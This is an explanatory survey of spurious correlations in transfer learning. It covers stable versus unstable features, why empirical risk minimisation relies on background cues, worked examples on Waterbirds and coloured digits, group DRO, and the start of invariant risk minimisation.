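# Spurious correlations in transfer learning, and why standard transfer fails when the target data cannot reveal them

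## Background: transfer learning, environments and unstable features

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that links inputs to labels in the training data but does not hold reliably elsewhere. The usual example is a program that sorts photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels stand in deserts, so a program that uses only the colour of the ground gets most pictures right but fails on a cow on a sandy beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) used this as a thought experiment, and much of the later literature repeats it.

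Now suppose the same program must also learn to tell sheep from antelopes. The sheep again stand mostly on grass and the antelopes mostly on sand, but all the photographs come from one place and are labeled only with the animal shown. Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, use these two tasks to pose the problem of spurious correlations in transfer learning. The cow photographs might show that the background is unreliable, but the program needs that information for the sheep task.

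The evidence for the well-known cow example is a few photographs that Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed to a commercial image tagger in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. It tagged a cow in an Alpine pasture as "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but for cows on a beach it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore" and no "cow". Their main experiment used images from wildlife cameras fixed at twenty sites in the American Southwest. A network trained on images from ten of the sites misclassified 19.06% of new images from those sites and 41.04% of images from sites not used in training. Cropping each image to the animal, which removed most of the scenery, reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at the training sites.

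### Carrying a classifier from one task to another

A classifier is a function f that predicts the label y of an input x, such as a photograph. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) is a number that is large when the prediction is bad. The default training method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts f to minimise the average loss over all training examples.

A neural network computes f in two stages. The first stage turns the photograph into a list of numbers, the representation Φ(x). The last layer then multiplies those numbers by weights w and adds them up to give a prediction. One of the numbers might track how green the lower half of the picture is. The weight on that number determines whether the prediction relies on greenness, so a classifier can represent the background without using it to make predictions.

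Transfer learning adapts a model from a source task, which it learns first, to a target task, usually because target data are scarce. There are three standard ways to do it:

- Reuse freezes the source representation and trains only a new last layer on the target data.
- Fine-tuning starts from the source representation and keeps training it on the target data. Beery and colleagues did this with their wildlife cameras, starting from a network that had already learned to classify the general photographs in ImageNet.
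- Multitask training fits one shared representation to both tasks at once, with a separate last layer for each.

These methods all transfer the ability to compute features, but not information about which features the target model should not use. Even if the source model is robust, the target model can still rely on the image background.

### Environments, stable features and unstable features

Explaining what is wrong with using the grass as a feature requires more than one batch of data. An environment is a set of examples collected under one set of circumstances, such as at one hospital, in one year or in one country. For Arjovsky and colleagues, environments can differ in location, time, measuring conditions and outside intervention. Examples in environment i follow a distribution Pᵢ(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of input x and label y.

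A stable feature C(x) is a property of the input that has the same relation to the label in every environment, so Pᵢ(y | C(x)) does not depend on i. The shape of the animal is meant to be such a feature. An unstable feature Z(x) is a property for which Pᵢ(y | Z(x)) differs between at least two environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which 80% of the cows in the first environment stand in green pastures, and 90% do in the second, where the photographs come from another country. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common and that the camels mirror the cows, with 20% and 10% of them on grass. Then an image with a green background shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. The background is a strong clue in both countries, but the change in its strength is evidence that it is an unstable feature. Pooling the two sets in equal parts and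 shuffling them removes this evidence, because only the average probability of 0.85 remains. Shuffling is routine practice. The makers of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, carefully mixed the writers across the training and test sets, which discarded the information about what stays the same from writer to writer.

Even data from several environments may not be enough to separate stable features from unstable ones. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) define a separation parameter γ, which measures how much the average value of the unstable features, given the stable ones, differs between environments. When γ is zero, it may be impossible to identify the stable part even with unlimited data. For example, if ten countries all photograph their cows on grass 80% of the time, having photos from all ten is no more help in separating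 cow from grass than having photos from one.

The definition is also relative to a set of environments, so calling a feature unstable is a claim about the environments where someone intends to use the classifier. Every correlation breaks somewhere if the set includes strange enough environments. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, criticize researchers for seldom saying which environments they have in mind, and the criticism seems fair.

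### What "unstable" does not mean

Bell and Wang read 287 papers on spurious correlations and found that the term had several meanings. The largest share, 126 papers, used it for correlations that fail to generalise to new data, which is close to "unstable" as defined above. Only 12 used the textbook statistical meaning, a correlation without causation.

A feature can be stable without being causal, or causal without being stable. Bell and Wang give the example of the tide and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, but both follow the phase of the moon, so the correlation is steady enough for brightness to be a useful predictor of the tide. An example of an unstable cause is a drug that lowers blood pressure only in carriers of some gene. The drug acts as a cause in every hospital, but if no record mentions the gene and the share of carriers varies between hospitals, the relation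 between taking the drug and getting better will vary too. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) makes the general point that an unchanging causal mechanism does not guarantee an unchanging best predictor when some of the causes are hidden.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under harder conditions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes shortcuts from spurious correlations, which are in the data and lead to a shortcut only when a model bases its decision on them. Data can therefore contain a spurious correlation that a model doesn't use. Suppose one camera leaves a faint grain in its pictures and happened to photograph most of the cows last year. The grain is an unstable feature, but if the animal's shape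 is easier to learn, a network may never come to depend on the grain. Experiments in *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) suggest that spurious features do damage only when they are easier to learn than the features that generalise.

Socially unwanted bias is different from instability. Most nurses are women and most chief executives of large American companies are men. As Bell and Wang note, these are in some sense stable facts about the world, but an image generator that reproduces them can still deserve criticism for reinforcing stereotypes. The correlation between cows and grass, by contrast, is unstable but socially harmless. Methods for detecting instability may therefore not find socially unwanted bias.

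### New inputs, or a new meaning for old ones

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways data can change between training and use. Under diversity shift, the classifier receives inputs unlike any in its training data, such as cows in snow. Under correlation shift, which directly concerns spurious correlations, the backgrounds are familiar but their relation to the label has changed, as in a country where ranchers keep their cows on sand. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) relates diversity shift to covariate shift, an older statistical notion in which the distribution of x changes but the probability of each label given x does not.

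Ye and colleagues also give each kind of shift a size. Write p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution. For a feature z with a few separate values, correlation shift is

½ Σ_z √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|,

where the outer sum runs over the values of z that occur in both. In the cow example, half the pictures have grass and half have sand in each country, and the probability of "cow" given grass moves from 0.8 to 0.9. The formula gives 0.1. If the second country reversed the pattern, with a probability of 0.2, it would give 0.6. Diversity shift is zero in both cases, because neither country has a background that the other lacks.

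The distinction matters in practice because most of the training methods that Ye and colleagues tested beat ERM on at most one kind of shift. They estimate that the wildlife-camera data mainly show diversity shift, so the best-known real experiment behind the cow story is mostly not a test of correlation shift. Clearer examples of correlation shift in their collection include a modified set of celebrity faces and a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label flips at test time.

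### Why average accuracy hides the problem

A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the unstable feature, so two animals and two backgrounds make four groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test bed, Waterbirds, which was built by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The table shows the group sizes alongside the results of two imaginary classifiers, one that uses only the background and one that uses only the bird and is right nine times in ten on any background.

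| Group | Training images | Share | Correct, background only | Correct, bird only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 90% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 90% |
| All images (average accuracy) | 4,795 | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| Worst group | | | 0% | 90% |

The classifier that uses no information about birds has the higher average accuracy, by five points. The ranking reverses when the classifiers are compared by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group a classifier handles worst, and this makes the failure clear.

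Real networks fall between these extremes. Sagawa and colleagues trained one with ERM and measured 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% in the worst group. Lifting the smallest group from 60% to 100% would raise the average by less than half a point, so anyone watching only the average has almost nothing to notice. (Their test set contains plenty of the rare combinations, and they weighted the average by the training shares, to show what a test on data like the training data would report.)

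To measure worst-group accuracy, someone has to know the unstable feature and sort the test images by it. The measure also leaves out other kinds of error. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models and found that higher worst-group accuracy tended to go with lower worst-case precision, which means that a model's predictions of its least reliable class are more often wrong. That could be a poor trade-off for a model that reads chest X-rays.

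### What the learner gets to know

How much can be done about an unstable feature depends heavily on what comes with the data. Four levels cover most of the literature.

Group labels record each training example's background as well as its animal. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses these labels to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. But group labels are expensive to collect. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compare five correction methods, four of which need group labels, and remark that such labels are rarely available in practice.

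With environments, the examples arrive in separate batches of known origin, without background annotations. Grouping examples this way takes less work than annotating backgrounds, because the place or date of collection is often already recorded. The learner must infer which features change their relation to the label from batch to batch.

A small balanced sample is an extra set of pictures in which cows and camels appear equally often on grass and on sand. Someone has to know the background of each picture to assemble this sample, but the large training set needs no background annotations. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) lists one method that uses such a sample, deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer.

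The last level has only input–label pairs, as in the sheep and antelope example. Yang and colleagues call this setting, without any attribute information, the hardest and most realistic. The missing information also makes it harder to check the finished model. If the validation data, the examples that engineers set aside to choose between models, come from the same source as the training data, they contain the same correlation. Delzer and Bender point out that average accuracy on them then overestimates how well the model will do elsewhere.

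### In what sense the target data cannot show the unstable feature

A network can easily detect the background in a sheep photograph from the pixels, but the target data contain no evidence that the background is an unstable feature. A feature is unstable if the probability of the label given that feature differs between environments. The target data come from only one environment, so they give only one value for the probability of "sheep" given grass, with no second value to compare it to.

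*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) raises a natural objection using the cow example. If grass appears with cows only 80% of the time, the first data set is already enough to prove that grass is not what makes a cow, and the second country is unnecessary. One could treat every photograph as its own environment and discard any feature that fails even once.

This works if the stable feature never fails. The same paper acknowledges that if some pictures labelled "cow" contain no cow, the rule starts to discard the features of cows as well. Suppose whoever labelled the sheep and antelopes got one distant animal in five wrong. Shape then agrees with the recorded label 80% of the time, which could be exactly as often as grass does, so the exceptions no longer separate the two. The rule can also fail by keeping the background, which has no exceptions if every sheep in the collection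 stands on grass and no antelope does. A short proof shows that no cleverer analysis of the pairs solves this problem in general.

The cow photographs can show that grass is an unstable feature if they come from countries where the correlation between grass and the label differs. This can help with the sheep if the features that were unstable in the source task have no causal link to the target label, an assumption Bao and colleagues state explicitly. The assumption seems safe for sheep and antelopes. If the target task were instead to identify the kind of land an animal lives on, grass would be the right feature to use, and learning from the cows to ignore it would make the classifier worse.

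## Why training for average accuracy relies on unstable features

Training for average accuracy can produce a classifier that relies on an unstable feature, such as the grass, for two reasons. First, the unstable feature sometimes predicts the label better than the stable one in the training data, so a classifier that uses it makes fewer mistakes there. Second, the training procedure sometimes produces a classifier that uses the unstable feature even when the stable one would be enough for a perfect score. Unlimited data would not fix the first problem, but it sometimes fixes the second.

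### When the unstable feature is the better predictor

*Predict then Interpolate* (Bao, Chang and Barzilay, 2021) describes a small artificial data set with two binary features and two environments. The stable feature x₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label y is generated from x₁ and matches it 80% of the time in both environments. The unstable feature x₂ is generated from y and matches it 100% of the time in environment 1 and 90% of the time in environment 2. Arjovsky and colleagues used the same kind of process to build a well-known data set of coloured digits, with shape as x₁ and colour as x₂.

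In an equal mix of the two environments, x₂ agrees with the label 95% of the time. The table gives counts for 1,000 examples from this mix and 1,000 from a new environment where x₂ agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

| | Pooled training data | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Both features agree with the label | 760 | 80 |
| Only x₁ agrees | 40 | 720 |
| Only x₂ agrees | 190 | 20 |
| Neither agrees | 10 | 180 |
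| Correct if the classifier follows x₁ | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
| Correct if the classifier follows x₂ | 950 (95%) | 100 (10%) |

ERM on the pooled data follows x₂. The two features disagree in 230 of the 1,000 training examples, and x₂ is right in 190 of those, so even the best possible classifier using both features always predicts x₂. x₁ only changes its confidence, which is about 99% when the features agree and 83% when they don't. In the new environment, this classifier is right 10% of the time, while one that used only x₁ would still be right 80% of the time.

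The sample size plays no part in this. A billion more examples would only make the estimate of 95% more precise. Changing the proportions of the mix would not help either, because x₂ agrees with the label between 90% and 100% of the time in any blend of the two environments. What counts for ERM is how strongly a feature predicts the label on average, and x₁ would win only if the pooled agreement of x₂ fell below 80%. In environment 1 alone x₂ is identical to the label, so a classifier trained there ignores x₁ completely. (The mistakes that this classifier makes in environment 2 are the starting point of Bao and colleagues' method for learning a stable one.)

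### When the stable feature would be enough

The example works because the label is noisy. Since x₁ is wrong one time in five, x₂ can improve the prediction. In many image tasks, the label has no such noise. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the bird in a Waterbirds picture fully determines the label, so the background adds no information once the bird is recognised. The best possible classifier for the training data therefore uses the bird alone, and it is also the best for any other mix of birds and backgrounds. Yet the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds got only 60% right in its worst group.

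An early explanation was simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. In one experiment, they made images by stacking a handwritten digit above a photograph. Zeros were always paired with cars, and ones with trucks. A network given only the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy, but four standard networks trained on the stacked images learned only the digits. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs had no effect.

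The bias toward simple features persisted even where it reduced accuracy. Shah and colleagues built artificial data in which a simple feature could give 95% accuracy and several complex ones could each give 100%. The networks used the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. When the researchers removed that feature, the same kinds of network reached 100% with the same number of examples, so the lower accuracy was not due to a lack of data or network capacity.

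In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur also asked why models fail on tasks that ought to be easy. They traced the failures to geometric and statistical skews that a spurious correlation creates in the data. Puli and colleagues later studied the geometric skew using an example simple enough to analyse completely. The label is +1 or −1, and each input has 300 coordinates: one equals the label, one is ten times an unstable feature that matches the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 are random noise. A linear classifier could get every input right by using only the coordinate that equals the label. The one they trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but it scored below 40% when the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Training for 50,000 passes over the data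 did not change this.

On test data, this classifier was right on about 90% of examples where the unstable feature matched the label and about 30% of those where it did not. It had classified the mismatched training examples correctly by memorising their noise. It had fewer weights (300) than training examples (1,000), so having too many parameters, which is often blamed, could not be the cause.

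### Why features with large variance need less weight

The explanation lies in which of the many perfect classifiers gradient descent finds. For a linear classifier with weights w, the margin of example i is yᵢ w·xᵢ, which is positive if the prediction is right and large if the example lies far from the boundary. When some linear classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent on the usual logistic loss converges to the direction of the maximum-margin classifier. This is the solution of

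minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a linear probe for average accuracy favours directions in which the data vary a lot. A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to a fixed representation, so training a new last layer on a reused representation is the same procedure.

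Centre the data and compute the covariance matrix. Its eigenvectors uₖ are perpendicular directions in the space of inputs, and the eigenvalue λₖ is the variance of the data along uₖ. Now rotate the data onto these directions and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every direction has variance 1. This is called whitening. The weights need the opposite rescaling to keep the predictions the same:

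zₖ = (uₖ·x) / √λₖ and vₖ = √λₖ (uₖ·w).

The two square roots cancel in the product, so w·x = v·z and every margin is unchanged. The squared length of the weights, however, becomes

‖w‖² = Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ.

Here vₖ measures how strongly direction k moves the classifier's output. The same influence adds 25 times less to the quantity being minimized along a direction with variance 25 than along one with variance 1. No term in the formula depends on whether a feature is stable, and the labels matter only through the requirement that every margin be at least 1. If the background accounts for more of the variation in a representation than the bird does, the classifier can get the same influence from the background with smaller weights.

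Holstege and colleagues show that the usual squared penalty on large weights has the same form, with each vₖ² divided by λₖ, so it pushes the classifier in the same direction.

Their simulation, which resembles the one by Puli and colleagues, has 1,000 training examples. Each has a stable feature close to ±1 and an unstable feature, multiplied by five, that matches the label in 90% of cases. The remaining coordinates are noise. ERM uses the unstable feature to classify much of the majority and fits the roughly 100 exceptions with the noise coordinates.

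A rough calculation shows why this is attractive. If we ignore the small scatter in the two features, their values are exactly ±1 and ±5. A classifier that uses only the stable feature needs a weight of 1, so ‖w‖² is 1. A classifier that uses only the unstable feature needs a weight of 0.2, which contributes 0.04 to ‖w‖² but leaves each exception with a margin of −1. The noise coordinates must then add 2 to each of those margins. In the simulation, the noise in each example has a squared length of about 400, and the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular because the space has thousands of dimensions. Correcting one exception therefore adds only 2²/400 = 0.01 to ‖w‖² and barely affects the others, so correcting all 100 adds about 1.

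Relying only on the stable feature is therefore about as good as relying only on the unstable one, but a mixture is better than either. A classifier that takes half its margin from each feature needs only half the correction from the noise, and ‖w‖² falls to about 0.5. On a new exception, the contributions of the two features nearly cancel, and the noise weights that corrected the training exceptions don't help. When exceptions are rarer, correcting them adds less to ‖w‖², so the best mixture relies more on the unstable feature. With 10 exceptions instead of 100, it takes nearly nine tenths of its margin from that feature.

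As Holstege and colleagues added noise coordinates, ERM did worse on test data in which the unstable feature carried no information. Fitting the classifier to whitened data gave nearly perfect accuracy in every group as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than examples. Beyond that point it was still much more accurate than ERM. Whitening changes the quantity to minimise to Σₖ vₖ², which no longer depends on the variances. It also connects to an earlier proposal by Puli and colleagues, who proved that a classifier in their example must rely on the stable feature alone if it has the same margin on every training example. On whitened data, the quantity to minimise is proportional to the average squared margin, so a solution with equal margins is optimal whenever one exists.

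The noise-fitting also occurs with real data. Delzer and Bender found that image models trained with ERM often had perfect accuracy on the minority groups in the training set, but consistently poor accuracy on the same groups in validation data.

The derivation explains a preference for features with large variance, but whether these are the unstable ones depends on the data. Holstege and colleagues give a counterexample from a language task, where the unstable features are negation words. These may not have large variance, and whitening made no clear difference to the result. The derivation also covers only linear classifiers, although *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) extends the eigenvalue account to neural networks through the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network's training as that of a linear model.

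LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a nonlinear case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their data, the label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input is informative without the other. A third input matches the label in most examples. A network with one hidden layer learns the third input exponentially fast. It then classifies the matching examples with a large margin, so they contribute little to further updates, and learning of the real rule stalls. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the matching examples and 0% on the rest.

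### Do more data, larger models or higher accuracy help?

That proof uses enough data for the network to learn the real rule if the third input were absent. But it assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that when the share is fixed, the network eventually learns the rule without forgetting the third input.

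Extra data helped more in other experiments. Zhou and colleagues trained models on coloured digits and tested them on digits where the link between colour and label had changed. With 500 training images, ERM scored 69%, against 82% for an oracle that saw the digits in grey. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90% and 93%, so the gap shrank from 13 points to 3. The oracle's 93% implies that shape nearly determines the label in this version of the task, which is the case in which theory allows extra data to help.

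Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a similar result for linear regression. If the labels depend only on the stable feature, and there are many more examples than features, unpenalised regression barely relies on the unstable one. Puli and colleagues' linear classifier failed even with more examples than weights, probably because the loss was different. Squared error penalises outputs above the target as well as below it, which pushes the margins towards a common value, while logistic loss keeps falling as the margins grow.

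The kind of data added also matters. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) examines robot models trained on large collections pooled from many smaller data sets. If each laboratory films its own few tasks from its own camera angle, a model can use the angle to infer which data set an example comes from, and hence which task is likely. Adding data from another laboratory with a different angle and task leaves this correlation in place. Variety within each data set and overlap between data sets weaken it.

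Larger models have had mixed results. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated pictures of four dog breeds. Each breed had a typical background in 97% of the images from one training environment and 87% from the other, and the breeds swapped backgrounds at test time. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's accuracy from 72% to 77% on the easiest version, but the gains from larger networks were inconsistent across training methods.

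Much larger models show the same unevenness. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tests vision-language models from 2025 on images that contradict what is usually true, as a picture of a five-legged dog would. On counting questions, GPT-5 answered 15% correctly and gave the answer that would normally be right in 84.5% of cases. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was more accurate than the 8-billion version on questions about whether something is present (74% versus 32%), but slightly less accurate on counting (13% versus 15%). These models were trained on vast mixed datasets, so nobody can trace each error to a particular correlation, but greater size alone evidently did not stop them from giving the usual answer.

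Longer reasoning does not reliably fix the problem either. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), language models predicted students' grades without any solved examples. When they reasoned for longer, some models relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress.

The most serious version of the objection is that, across many benchmarks, models that do better on data like their training data also do better on shifted data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. If that held generally, engineers could simply maximise ordinary accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that the pattern can come from averaging over very different examples. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per data set, recorded which shifted test images each model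 got right, and searched for large subsets on which better ordinary accuracy went with worse shifted accuracy. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy across models was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 on a subset with 77% of the images. For several data sets, the table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Data set | Shifted test examples | Largest subset with a negative trend | Share |
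|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in different art styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Because Salaudeen and colleagues searched for negative trends, the shares don't measure how often one would occur in deployment. But chance is not a good explanation for these trends. The researchers checked the subsets on models they had not used in the search, and subsets picked at random kept the positive trend.

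Noisy labels can reverse the trend for a whole data set, so that shifted accuracy falls as ordinary accuracy rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noise combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. In its experiments on coloured digits and satellite images, the two accuracies rose together when there was little label noise and moved in opposite directions when there was a lot. On the satellite images, stopping training before the models had fitted the noisy labels preserved the positive trend. This is consistent with the simulations, where memorising the exceptions lets a model rely on the unstable feature.

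Tuning for ordinary accuracy can favor models that rely on unstable features. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty strength with the lowest test loss on data like the training data lies in a range where the model relies on the unstable feature. Within that range, a stronger penalty increases this reliance.

### When ERM transfers well

ERM is nonetheless hard to beat on many standard tests. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared it with specialised methods on seven multi-environment datasets and found that carefully tuned ERM matched the best of them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, offer the explanation that most popular benchmarks do not contain a shift that makes the spurious correlation harmful. This makes the benchmarks weaker evidence of robustness,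 but ERM is a sensible choice in real situations where such a shift is also absent.

In the two-feature example, following x₂ is more accurate than following x₁ in any environment where x₂ agrees with the label more than 80% of the time. A hospital that will use a model on next month's patients, with the same scanners and referral habits, may well be in such an environment, and dropping the unstable feature would then reduce the model's accuracy with no benefit. ERM also transfers when the stable feature determines the label and training finds that feature. Training is more likely to find it when data are plentiful and varied, and when the unstable feature does not dominate the variance of the representation.

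*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) describes a method meant to gain the benefit of an unstable feature without the risk. For each new environment, a decision tree uses simple statistics of the inputs to select the features for prediction. In simulations, this generally gave lower error than always keeping or always dropping the unstable feature, although with few environments and noisy outcomes it could do worse than always keeping it. The tree can learn when to drop the feature only if the feature's relation to the outcome fails in some training environments.

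## Learning a stable classifier from groups or environments

A training method that avoids unstable features needs information that ERM does not use. Group DRO needs a record of the unstable feature for every training example. Invariant risk minimisation and Predict then Interpolate need only a record of which environment each example came from. In a transfer problem, usually only the source task has either kind of information.

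### Group DRO

Each training example for group DRO consists of an input x, a label y and a group g, such as "waterbird on land". If θ stands for the weights of the network and L_g(θ) for its average loss on the training examples of group g, the method solves

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ).

The network never receives the group g as an input, so it can classify new images whose group is unknown. Minimising the largest group loss also protects against changes in the mix of groups, because the loss on any mix is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the largest of them.

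In the two-feature example, x₁ agrees with the label 80% of the time everywhere, while the agreement of x₂ varies. Suppose someone records x₂ and sorts the examples into four groups by label and x₂. Since x₁ agrees with the label 80% of the time in each group, a classifier that uses only x₁ has the same loss in all four. Using x₂ would lower the loss in the groups where x₂ is right but raise it by more in the groups where x₂ is wrong. The classifier with the lowest worst-group loss therefore does not use x₂.

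Sagawa and colleagues train such a classifier with an algorithm that gradually shifts weight toward groups with high loss. They found that an earlier algorithm, which worked on whichever group currently had the highest loss, was unstable in some settings. In their algorithm, every group g has a weight q_g, and the weights start equal. At each step, the algorithm draws an example from some group g, multiplies q_g by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then makes a gradient update to the network, scaled by q_g.

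For example, suppose two groups have losses of 0.1 and 2.1, and the step size is 0.1. One update for each group changes the weights from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.45 and 0.55. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the weights would be 0.12 and 0.88, and training would focus mostly on the second group. Training takes less than 5% longer than with ERM.

### Waterbirds, and why large networks need strong regularisation

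For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. The validation images, like the test images, show each kind of bird equally often on land and water, which makes tuning easier than in most applications.

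Group DRO at first gave disappointing results. With standard settings, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but it made no difference on a dataset of celebrity faces where the label is hair colour and the unstable feature is gender. The networks were large enough to classify almost every training image correctly, even in the rare groups, so the loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had little left to reduce. The errors appeared only on new images from the rare groups.

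Sagawa and colleagues solved this by stopping the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights (10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds) or by ending training after a single pass over the data. The network then has to misclassify some training images, and the objective determines which ones. Under ERM, the errors fall on the rare groups because they hardly affect the average loss, but group DRO cannot neglect those groups because it minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images.

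| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | Faces, ERM | Faces, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation alone made ERM worse, so the gain comes from combining it with the group objective. The right kind of regularisation also depends on the model. Early stopping helped a language model trained to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, but stronger weight penalties did not.

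Even with a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, and 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is the group's number of training examples and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The small group can then still count as the worst after its training loss has fallen below that of the other groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

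In the final comparison, with all methods tuned on the balanced validation set, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 63.7% for ERM, but its average accuracy was lower, at 93.5% compared with 97.0%. Drawing training images equally often from the four groups achieved most of the worst-group gain without a minimax objective, reaching 88.0%. Equal sampling uses fixed weights, regardless of how hard each group is to fit, and on the sentence task its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

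The group labels do not have to be perfect. In one test on the face data, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a related one, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses. Group DRO on the resulting 64 groups still reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used gender. But someone had to suspect the right kind of feature and label it throughout the training set.

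### Why environments cannot simply serve as groups

Environments are easier to record than backgrounds, but group DRO fails when it uses each environment as a group. We can see why in the two-feature example, where x₂ agrees with the label 100% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2.

The best classifier for environment 2 uses both features but always predicts x₂ when they disagree. Its average logistic loss is 0.25 in environment 2 and 0.10 in environment 1. A classifier that uses only x₁ has a loss of 0.50 in both. Group DRO selects the first classifier because its higher loss is in environment 2, where no other classifier does better. This is the same classifier that ERM would learn from environment 2 alone, and it fails in a new environment just as ERM on the pooled data does.

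Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a classifier that minimises the worst environment's loss is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. Group DRO on environments therefore amounts to choosing the proportions in which to mix them. In every mix of these two environments, x₂ agrees with the label at least 90% of the time, so no choice of proportions removes the correlation. The method would work if the correlation were reversed in one of the environments, because some mix would then cancel it, but most collections of cow photographs include no country where cows are usually photographed away from grass.

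### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, looks for a representation on which the same last layer is optimal in every environment. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, the problem is

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must minimise R_e(w∘Φ) for every e.

Here w∘Φ computes the representation Φ and then applies the last layer w. For the usual losses, the condition holds when the average label given Φ(x) is the same in every environment, which is close to the definition of a stable feature.

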